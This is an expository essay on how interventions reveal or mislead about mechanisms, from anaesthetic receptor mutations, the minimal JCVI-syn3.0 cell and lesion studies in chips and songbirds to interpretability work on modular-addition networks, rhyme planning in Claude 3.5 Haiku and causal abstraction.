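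Researchers then bred mice with this change. In one strain, β3(N265M), the amino acid methionine replaces asparagine at position 265 of the β3 subunit. Etomidate and propofol no longer kept these mice still or depressed their breathing, and were less effective at making them unconscious. But low doses of etomidate still sedated them. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* compares them with a strain changed at the same position in β2. Low doses of etomidate no longer sedated those mice, but the drug could still make them unconscious and keep them still. Different versions of the receptor thus produce different parts of anaesthesia.

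A century of successful dosing could not have shown this, because each dose raised the drug's concentration in the membranes, in the GABA-A receptors and in every other protein it could reach. Whether etomidate keeps an animal still by disturbing membranes or by acting through β3 receptors, more of the drug should mean less movement, so no number of doses can decide between the two accounts. The mutation blocks the β3 route and leaves the drug and the membranes unchanged. If the membrane account were right, the mutant mice should have gone still at the usual dose. They kept moving, as the β3 account predicts.

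Dosing showed beyond doubt that the drugs cause unconsciousness. But to choose between explanations of how they do so, researchers had to intervene on a step between the drug and its effect.

The mouse experiment has its own flaws. Abdulzahir, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, found that mice with such mutations have memory deficits even without the drugs, and the mutations also change the receptor's sensitivity to GABA. The intervention was therefore somewhat fat-handed. Researchers also did not know exactly how the mutation protects the mice. As late as 2014, Stewart, Pierce and colleagues, in *Mutations at Beta N265 in γ-Aminobutyric Acid Type A Receptors*, wrote that evidence of contact between the drugs and this amino acid was lacking. These flaws make it harder to say what the receptor normally does, but they do little to support the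 membrane account, which does not explain why the mice would resist the drugs.

The result also does not extend to all anaesthetics. According to *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, β3(N265M) mice are only partly resistant to being immobilised by isoflurane, and the gas impairs their memory as much as that of ordinary mice. Isoflurane must therefore also act by other routes.

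According to recent reviews, research on anaesthesia has moved from membranes to proteins and then to circuits of nerve cells, without settling on one account. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) says it is unclear which molecular targets matter most for clinical anaesthesia. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) still lists membrane changes, along with protein binding, as possible mechanisms, but focuses mainly on the circuits they disrupt. There may be no single mechanism, as *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (2026) notes that anaesthetics do not all affect the same pathways. Under ketamine, it adds, the brain still processes sensations but fails to integrate them.

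Some researchers still hope to find a single target for anaesthetics. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), a speculative paper about consciousness and microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, cites the Meyer-Overton correlation as evidence for one. This is weak evidence, because the luciferase experiment showed that a firefly enzyme that plays no part in anaesthesia fits the correlation, and many other proteins could fit it too.

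As of 2026, researchers know a good deal about how etomidate and propofol keep an animal still, much less about the inhaled gases, and even less about why any of these drugs removes consciousness. "Poorly understood" is therefore too broad a description of anaesthesia.

### From the cure to the cause

Knowing where a drug acts doesn't establish what caused the illness it treats. Inferring a disease's cause from a successful treatment is called reasoning *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from what helps". Lacasse and Leo (2005) point out in *Serotonin and Depression* that the fact that aspirin cures headaches doesn't prove that headaches come from a lack of aspirin.

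They were mainly criticizing the advertising for SSRIs, a class of antidepressants. These drugs slow the removal of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Advertisements told patients that depression might come from a serotonin imbalance and that the drug would correct it. Direct evidence of a deficiency was lacking, so people often cited the drugs' success instead. But raising serotonin might lift someone's mood by compensating for a fault elsewhere, or by dulling emotions in general. Part of the benefit may also be a placebo effect.

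Lacasse and Leo list results that fit badly with the deficiency account. Lowering people's serotonin did not consistently make them depressed. The antidepressants bupropion and reboxetine did as well as SSRIs in trials, although neither affects serotonin much. The trial results remove a reason for believing in a deficiency, but they don't refute it, since a drug may work by another route.

Researchers still disagree about serotonin's role in depression. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 review co-written by the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff, found no consistent evidence of an association between the two. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (2026) reports that critics objected that the review's conclusions differed from those of some studies it included. Others replied that psychiatrists had always known the theory was too simple. *Fifty years on*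 (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) sets out the evidence for a role for serotonin, drawing on both brain imaging and drug studies. The success of the drugs cannot settle the question alone.

A cure can sometimes point to a cause. If an antacid relieves a patient's chest pain and a heart drug does not, the doctor has some reason to suspect heartburn. Other research has already established what each drug does and what usually causes such pain, so the cure helps her choose between causes she already understands.

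### A living cell with 149 unexplained genes

Nobody knows what fraction of the mechanism of anaesthesia remains unexplained, but researchers can count the unexplained genes in one bacterium.

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a chemical copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and transplanted it into cells of a related species. This produced JCVI-syn1.0, the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome. The team had encoded in its DNA a version of the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. The remark implies that understanding a thing requires being able to create it. The strong version of the test needs the converse, that anyone who can create a thing understands it, and the team's next project is evidence against that.

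The team aimed to build the smallest genome that would let a cell live in a rich laboratory broth. It based its first design on existing knowledge of what the genes do and synthesised it in eight segments. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, this design did not produce a viable cell.

The researchers therefore relied on breaking genes to find out which ones mattered. They used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome at random and usually disable the gene they land in. Cells with a broken copy of a gene turn up among the survivors only if the gene is not essential. Some cells survive at first but disappear over several generations because their neighbours grow faster, and researchers call the broken genes in those cells quasi-essential.

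*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) explains why this still does not give a minimal genome directly. Two genes may do the same job, so a cell can lose either one but not both. The team had to build reduced genomes and test whether cells carrying them grew. After three cycles, in 2016, it produced JCVI-syn3.0, which had 473 genes, fewer than any organism that grows independently in nature. The new cell doubled about every three hours, compared with one hour for its natural parent.

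Nobody could name a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes. Biologists recognised the general type of function for 84 of these, such as the class of reaction a protein carries out, but the functions of the other 65 were unknown. The team could still build the cell because they could use transposons to test whether it needed a gene without knowing what the gene did.

The cells also grew into long filaments. To correct this, the researchers put back 19 genes and removed two others, which gave them JCVI-syn3A, a round cell that grows faster. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues traced the normal shape to seven of the restored genes. Five of the seven had no known function, so the researchers could control the cell's shape without being able to explain how most of those genes affected it.

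Biologists have found likely functions for many of the unexplained genes since 2016. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, asked what an engineer would have to include in any working cell, then looked for genes that might do those jobs. Others proposed tasks that earlier lists had overlooked, such as neutralising toxic by-products and removing damaged proteins. Breuer and colleagues mapped 338 chemical reactions in JCVI-syn3A. If the cell needs a reaction that no known gene accounts for, an unexplained gene becomes a candidate.

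The latest count comes from Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They started with 56 genes that still had no informative description and compared their proteins with known ones, using both sequences and the shapes predicted by the program AlphaFold. They found likely relatives for 16, which leaves about 40. One of the 16 looks like a protein that carries sugars across the cell membrane, which would make sense because JCVI-syn3.0 has genes for processing certain sugars but no known way of taking them in.

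These predictions still need experimental tests. Even a correct match may not reveal what a gene does, because at least five of the 16 resemble enzymes that have lost parts they need to work. Yet the cell dies or grows poorly when a transposon lands in any of the five. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that in some cases the insertion also disturbs neighbouring genes. If so, the intervention was fat-handed, and the gene may not be essential.

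Losing another gene puts JCVI-syn3.0 cells at a disadvantage. The gene resembles one for an antitoxin, a protein that protects the cell from a poison made by the neighbouring gene. Without the antitoxin, the poison should kill the cell, but JCVI-syn3.0 no longer has the poison gene. Mushegian and colleagues suspect that the antitoxin has a second job, which nobody has identified.

What the field can build can therefore be counted separately from what it understands. In 2016 the team could build all 473 genes into a living cell but knew the specific functions of 324, or 68 per cent. Since then the number of completely unexplained genes has fallen from about 65 to about 40, if the predictions hold, while the genome of JCVI-syn3.0 has stayed the same. The exact roles of some of the 84 genes of known general type are also still unknown, so more than 40 genes are not fully understood.

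A list of gene functions is a crude measure of understanding, since someone might know what every gene does and still be unable to predict how the cell would respond to a change. Breuer and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding by testing such predictions. They removed genes from a mathematical model of the cell's metabolism, predicted whether the cell would still grow, and compared the predictions with the results of transposon experiments. The agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is substantial understanding of part of the cell, but the model covers only 155 of JCVI-syn3A's 493 genes.

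Building one minimal cell has not yet made it easy to design the next. *Mesoplasma florum*, a related bacterium, shares 409 protein-coding genes with JCVI-syn3.0 and has 57 essential genes of its own. An obvious design for a second minimal cell would combine the two sets, but the review "Mesoplasma florum" says that it remains difficult to predict whether such a cell would live, and that most synthetic genome projects still proceed by trial and error.

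## Lesions in a microprocessor and in songbirds: interventions that mislead

The team behind the minimal cell found out which genes the cell needed by breaking them. Neuroscientists have reasoned about brains in the same way since the nineteenth century. If damage to one area (a lesion) takes away a behaviour, they conclude that the area was necessary for it. This reasoning is hard to check on a brain because nobody has an independent account of how a brain produces speech or movement. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried it on a machine that engineers understand completely.

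### The Donkey Kong transistor

The microprocessor was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how the processor's 3,510 switching transistors connect. They then wrote a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

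Jonas and Kording used a simulated microprocessor to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. These figures add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors, so one of them must be slightly off. The simulation is deterministic, so repeating a test gives the same result.

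The 6502 went on sale in 1975, before any of the three games existed, so nobody designed a part of it for Donkey Kong. If disabling one of the 186 transistors stops only that game, calling it the Donkey Kong transistor would wrongly suggest that it does something special for the game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading".

A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong needs a circuit before its first frame and the other two games don't, damaging that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the circuit that early. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the games don't need the 1,565 transistors that made no difference, since a game may need some of them only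 after the first frame.

This intervention was much cleaner than anything possible in a brain. Holding a transistor on is only one way to break it, and holding it off might give different counts, but the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. The error comes afterwards, in concluding that a part computes a behaviour because the behaviour fails without it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they had also controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation. A better theory would have helped too, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them.

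Lesions might be more informative in brains than in chips. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a damaged chip either runs or crashes, whereas damage to neurons is more likely to change behaviour subtly. A partial deficit, such as slurred speech, can reveal more about a part's role than a blank screen does. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors requires caution, but they note that lesions are harder to interpret in brains because healthy regions can take over from damaged ones. Removing a larger piece, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the console's functions, but they regard locating a function as only a first step towards understanding it.

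### Silencing an area and removing it

In living brains, an intervention can also do more than the experimenter intends. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise paw movements for the task. The researchers then injected muscimol into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forepaw. Muscimol acts on the GABA-A receptor, as etomidate does, and temporarily silences nerve cells. The five injected rats became much worse at the task.

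By the usual reasoning, this showed that the skill depended on the motor cortex. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an accident that cast doubt on that conclusion. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy the area permanently with a toxin. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat could still press the lever correctly. Other rats with such lesions also kept the skill. Yet when the team used pulses of light to make cells in the same area fire, even a 50-millisecond pulse disrupted the skill.

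The team could investigate the cause further in zebra finches, because the circuits that control birdsong are better mapped. An area called HVC generates the timing of the song, and a neighbouring area called Nif sends it excitatory signals. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the change. But after the team destroyed Nif, birds sang almost exactly as before when they resumed singing two days later.

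To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif, HVC activity dropped immediately, and some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. HVC's background activity recovered over the next few hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Larger lesions of Nif disturbed HVC more.

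Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC can produce the song without information from Nif, but that its cells are adjusted to receiving excitation from Nif. If that excitation stops suddenly, many HVC cells no longer reach the threshold for firing. Over hours and days, the cells become more excitable until they can fire without Nif. The researchers built this into a computer model of HVC as a chain of cell groups, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, activity spread more slowly and often died out before the end of the chain. The model therefore predicted that birds would temporarily sing more slowly and break off early, and they did. Other mechanisms could explain the recovery, as Otchy and colleagues acknowledge.

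They call an area *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs, and *permissive* if it supplies neither but the behaviour still fails when the area is suddenly silenced. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, though it helps young birds learn their song.

Whether silencing Nif was a fat-handed intervention depends on the claim being tested. It was a clean test of the true claim that a sudden loss of activity in Nif disrupts song, because the disturbance of HVC lies on the causal path from Nif to song. But it was a fat-handed test of whether Nif supplies information for the song, because it also removed the excitation that keeps HVC working. An experimenter who had only the muscimol results could easily take them as evidence for the second claim, and repeating the injections would never reveal the mistake.

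Silencing some cells can activate others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who silenced cells in the hippocampus that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. The animals lost their preference for the place, but the silencing also activated a separate group of previously quiet cells. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* attributes the change to a new map of the place formed by those cells. The loss of preference alone therefore does not show that the silenced cells stored it.

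### Permanent lesions can mislead too

Permanent lesions are not necessarily more reliable than temporary ones. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that if an animal recovers from a lesion, the area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have compensated for its loss. Otchy and colleagues tried to exclude relearning by choosing skills that the animals could not practise during recovery, but a brain might compensate without practice.

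*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, another songbird study, reports that permanently muting many of the inhibitory cells in HVC ruined the song for 30 to 90 days. The birds then sang much as they had before, although some of HVC's activity remained abnormal. Someone who tested the birds only after they recovered might have concluded that those cells had nothing to do with singing.

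A more recent experiment supports the view that Nif is permissive. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used 200-millisecond pulses of light to interfere with Nif's connections to HVC while four birds were singing. The song did not measurably change, even though similar light had altered HVC's activity under anaesthesia. This result would be expected if HVC did not depend on Nif for moment-to-moment instructions, but a stronger disturbance might have changed the song.

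### Lesions in combination

Lesioning one part at a time also misses parts that have a backup. Monkeys move their eyes using two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each with its own connection to the circuits that drive the eye muscles. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing either area alone causes only a passing deficit, whereas losing both causes a lasting one. Each area therefore looks dispensable when it is the only one lesioned, like the bacterial genes that do the same job.

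Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) responded directly to the microprocessor study in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a small neural network with 12 inputs and six possible actions to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time, and then in many combinations.

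To combine the results they used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. The method adds the parts one by one in some order and notes how much the score changes when each part joins. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of parts already present when part i joins and v is the score that a set of parts achieves.

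Suppose a network scores 100 if it has part A, part B or both, and 0 otherwise. Removing either part alone doesn't change the score, so single lesions make both look useless. But if the parts are added one at a time, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 50 for each. Shapley values always add up to the whole network's score, provided the score is 0 when every part is missing.

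Single lesions in the game-playing network gave contradictory results. Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, did little harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. This is likely because the wrong signals from a neuron without its feedback do more harm than no signals at all. In the analysis of combined lesions, neuron 0 ranked first in importance, mostly because of that same connection.

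This is an improvement, but a Shapley value still measures only how much a part matters, not what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's workings to find that the crucial connections let two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. The method also requires much more computation as systems grow, because a system with N parts has 2ᴺ possible combinations. Even for this small network, the researchers had to sample them.

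### Known answers in stroke patients

Researchers don't choose where human brain lesions occur, and strokes follow the blood supply, so they tend to damage certain areas together. This violates Woodward's fourth condition, because damage to the area under study goes along with damage to others that might cause the deficit. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They took the real damage of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented functions that depended on only one or two of them. They then gave each lesion inference method the damage and the invented test scores, and checked whether it found the right areas.

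Methods that analyzed one area at a time wrongly identified several areas as responsible, even when only one was. Two methods that analyzed all the areas jointly, one of them based on Shapley values, did considerably better. This held whether the invented function failed all at once or declined in proportion to the damage.

Zavaglia and colleagues cite a less favourable comparison by Ivanova and colleagues, which found no clear advantage for eight joint methods over five single-area ones. Zavaglia's team may also have helped the joint methods by training them in two or three ways and keeping the most accurate results. If that means accuracy at finding the right areas, doctors could not select results this way, since they don't know which areas are right in real patients.

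### Changing a pattern

Better interventions can also reduce the risk of error. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* warns that switching a whole class of cells strongly on or off erases their natural timing and may push a network outside its normal operating range. Smaller, graded changes are less likely to do either and let a researcher check whether the effect grows with the size of the change.

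An intervention that changes a behaviour in a specific way is also more informative than one that destroys it. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* cites experiments in which altering the responses of cells selective for a direction of motion changed the direction that animals perceived. Altering cells selective for faces biased animals towards classifying objects as faces. A general disturbance might well make an animal worse at judging motion, but there is little reason to expect it to shift the judgement towards the direction those cells prefer. Such results are therefore stronger evidence than the effects of a lesion, though the cells might still only pass on a signal computed elsewhere.

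### Lesions in artificial networks

Researchers who study neural networks also use the lesion method, which they call ablation. Besides zeroing activations or overwriting them with values from another input, they can add random noise or substitute an average over many inputs, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. The songbird experiments suggest that the choice matters because zeroing activations may remove both the information they carry and a background level that later layers rely on, much as muscimol did in Nif. Substituting the average keeps the background level and removes most of the information.

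A trained network also has fixed weights, so it will not gradually adjust to a lesion as HVC did. Researchers cannot identify a permissive part by waiting for the network to recover. Finding a part that matters is not enough to decide what to do with it either. In language models, for example, the place where a fact seems to be stored need not be the best place to edit it.

Some researchers still want to use brain lesions as a standard for judging work on language models. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that lesions show which computations are necessary. It notes that modern methods predict over 60 per cent of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia, a loss of language, from the location of the damage alone. Such predictions are useful for prognosis, but damage to the Donkey Kong transistor also predicts perfectly that the game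 won't start, and this doesn't identify what the transistor computed.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks, which resemble brains more than a microprocessor does. She sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how such a network works, because researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer their analysis towards it. She also wants more than an account that feels right, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She proposes that a method succeeds if the account it produces correctly predicts the results of new experiments on the network. Lesioning every transistor on a chip does not meet that standard, but some interventions on small neural networks do, because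 the researchers had correctly identified the mechanism before they intervened.

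## Modular addition and rhyming verse: interventions predicted from a mechanism

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 10 + 4 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to add modulo 113 and worked out from the weights how the networks did it. Jonas and Kording had to break a microprocessor's transistors one by one to see which mattered, but Nanda's team could use their account of the addition to predict which parts of the network mattered.

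The network they studied most closely is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with only one layer. It takes two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while still failing on the others, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

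### Addition on a circle

If each number is represented as an angle, adding numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn returns to zero. The network does this addition in three steps.

1. It turns each input into points on several circles. For an input a, the point has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. Here P is 113, and k is the frequency, the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
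2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at every frequency and adds up the results. The total is the score of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If a + b − c is a multiple of P, this happens at every frequency, so the right answer gets the highest possible score.

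Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, because 8 − 7 = 1. For c = 1, a + b − c is 7, so at frequency 1 the angle is 2π and the cosine is 1. For c = 2 the angle is 12π/7 and the cosine is 0.62. The full scores at frequencies 1 and 2 are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
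| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second raises the margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. At P = 113, a single frequency would barely work, since the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

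### Removing the frequencies

On this account, removing one of the five key frequencies should make the model perform worse. Without frequency 52, for example, the closest wrong answer would score 3.2 out of 4, and the correct answer's lead would shrink from 2.4 to 0.8. Removing all the other frequencies should do no harm, because the algorithm doesn't use them.

Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions by splitting the network's scores into frequencies and setting some of them to zero. They measured the effect on the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The intact network's loss was 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, so it was nearly certain of the right answers. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Removing all the other frequencies at once cut the loss by 70 per cent, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so they had been adding a little noise.

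Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the key frequencies for standing out in the network, and removing the largest parts of the scores would probably do the most damage on almost any account. The better tests were further inside the network and depended on the trigonometry. According to the account, the final scores depend on only ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. They also removed every term from each neuron except those that depend on a + b, which are all the algorithm needs, and the loss fell by 77 per cent.

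Nanda and colleagues then used the account to explain grokking. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would do using only the key frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network got better at unseen pairs. The jump on unseen pairs came only once training, which penalised large weights, had removed the memorised answers. The seemingly sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process. However, they could not predict when it would come, and they warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work on a very simple task.

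### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the Clock and reports that networks with a similar structure often learn another one, the Pizza. Instead of multiplying sines and cosines, a Pizza network in effect takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. That midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

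The second factor depends only on the sum, so the network can get the answer from it. The first factor depends on the difference and is close to zero when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network then gets almost no information from that circle and has to rely on the others, while a Clock network doesn't have this weakness. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, and networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention vary. Many networks also run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

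A Pizza network also relies on a few frequencies, so removing them would ruin it too. The most striking intervention on the Clock network, removing its frequencies, therefore could not have shown that it was a Clock. A researcher would have to look at cases where the two accounts make different predictions, such as pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a circle.

Whether the algorithms differ also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues. In one Pizza network, a cluster of neurons responds strongly to roughly every fourth number, which narrows the answer to those numbers. Other clusters use different spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. At this more abstract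 level, Nanda's account covers more networks but gives less detail about each.

The account has also helped explain how networks multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of these networks found a dense jumble of frequencies, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes to the use of a method suited to addition. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and modular arithmetic has its own logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so 3 × 5 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the researchers ordered the numbers by these logarithms, the jumble became a few clear frequencies, and they found that the network was running a Clock on the logarithms. They had to work out the right ordering first, but could then reuse the earlier explanation.

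### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Commercial language models are far larger, and nobody has a complete account of one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Its individual neurons tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. For a given prompt, the team traced which features influenced which others. The resulting diagram describes the second network, so they tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

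One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". In the diagram, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model planned ahead, although Anthropic recounts that the team had guessed it wrote word by word without much forethought.

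If these features guide the line, changing them at the line break should change how it ends, and perhaps the words that lead up to the ending. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different phrase in the middle of the line to suit "habit". They then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote a line about a meadow that ended with "green". One printed example ends with "a timid hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

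This is not an impressive method of control, because asking the model to end the line with "green" would probably work more than 70 per cent of the time. The better evidence is that when the team made the same change at one position after another in the "rabbit" poem, it affected the rhyme only at the line break. A general push towards the word "green" should have worked at least as well near the end of the line.

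The team could also change one step of a computation while leaving others alone, which Woodward counts as a sign of understanding. Claude seems to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state as Texas and then naming its capital. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model output "Sacramento".

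Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are selected successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems, either because the imitation missed some features or because Claude doesn't always plan. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to set the "synonym" features to six times their usual level.

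Later work suggests that this kind of planning is common but often shallow. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if the same internal representation causes both the word and something earlier that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering them towards a planned word can bring out more planning. This complicates the result from the 25 poems, because a model that writes towards a word researchers have added is shown to be able to plan, but we don't learn how often it plans without intervention.

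### Matching any network to any algorithm

Lindsey's team judged by eye whether Claude's behaviour fitted their account. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable and changing the matching activations always have the same effect.

Suppose a network must say whether two pairs of shapes are either both matched or both mismatched. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. If the left pair is mismatched and the right pair matches, the answer is no. Researchers then replace the "left pair" activations in this run with those from a run in which the left pair matched. If the network works like the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps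 that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

Individual neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables, so researchers use a computer to search for a mapping between activations and variables. They usually restrict the search to rotations, which combine activations linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task, under certain conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that the network can still produce any answer from every layer.

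The result is possible because a sufficiently complicated map can do the computing itself. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. In untrained language models with random weights, the swaps still matched the algorithm 100 per cent of the time, so by this measure alone an untrained network would count as perfectly understood.

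Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. The scores of linear maps also tracked the models' real ability much more closely, although they were sometimes higher than the model's own. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information.

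In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a similar defence of the approach, which Geiger and Icard helped to develop. All three accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow. They connect this problem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues think researchers should settle such questions by asking which accounts generalise and predict well, which would rule out the map that failed on new names.

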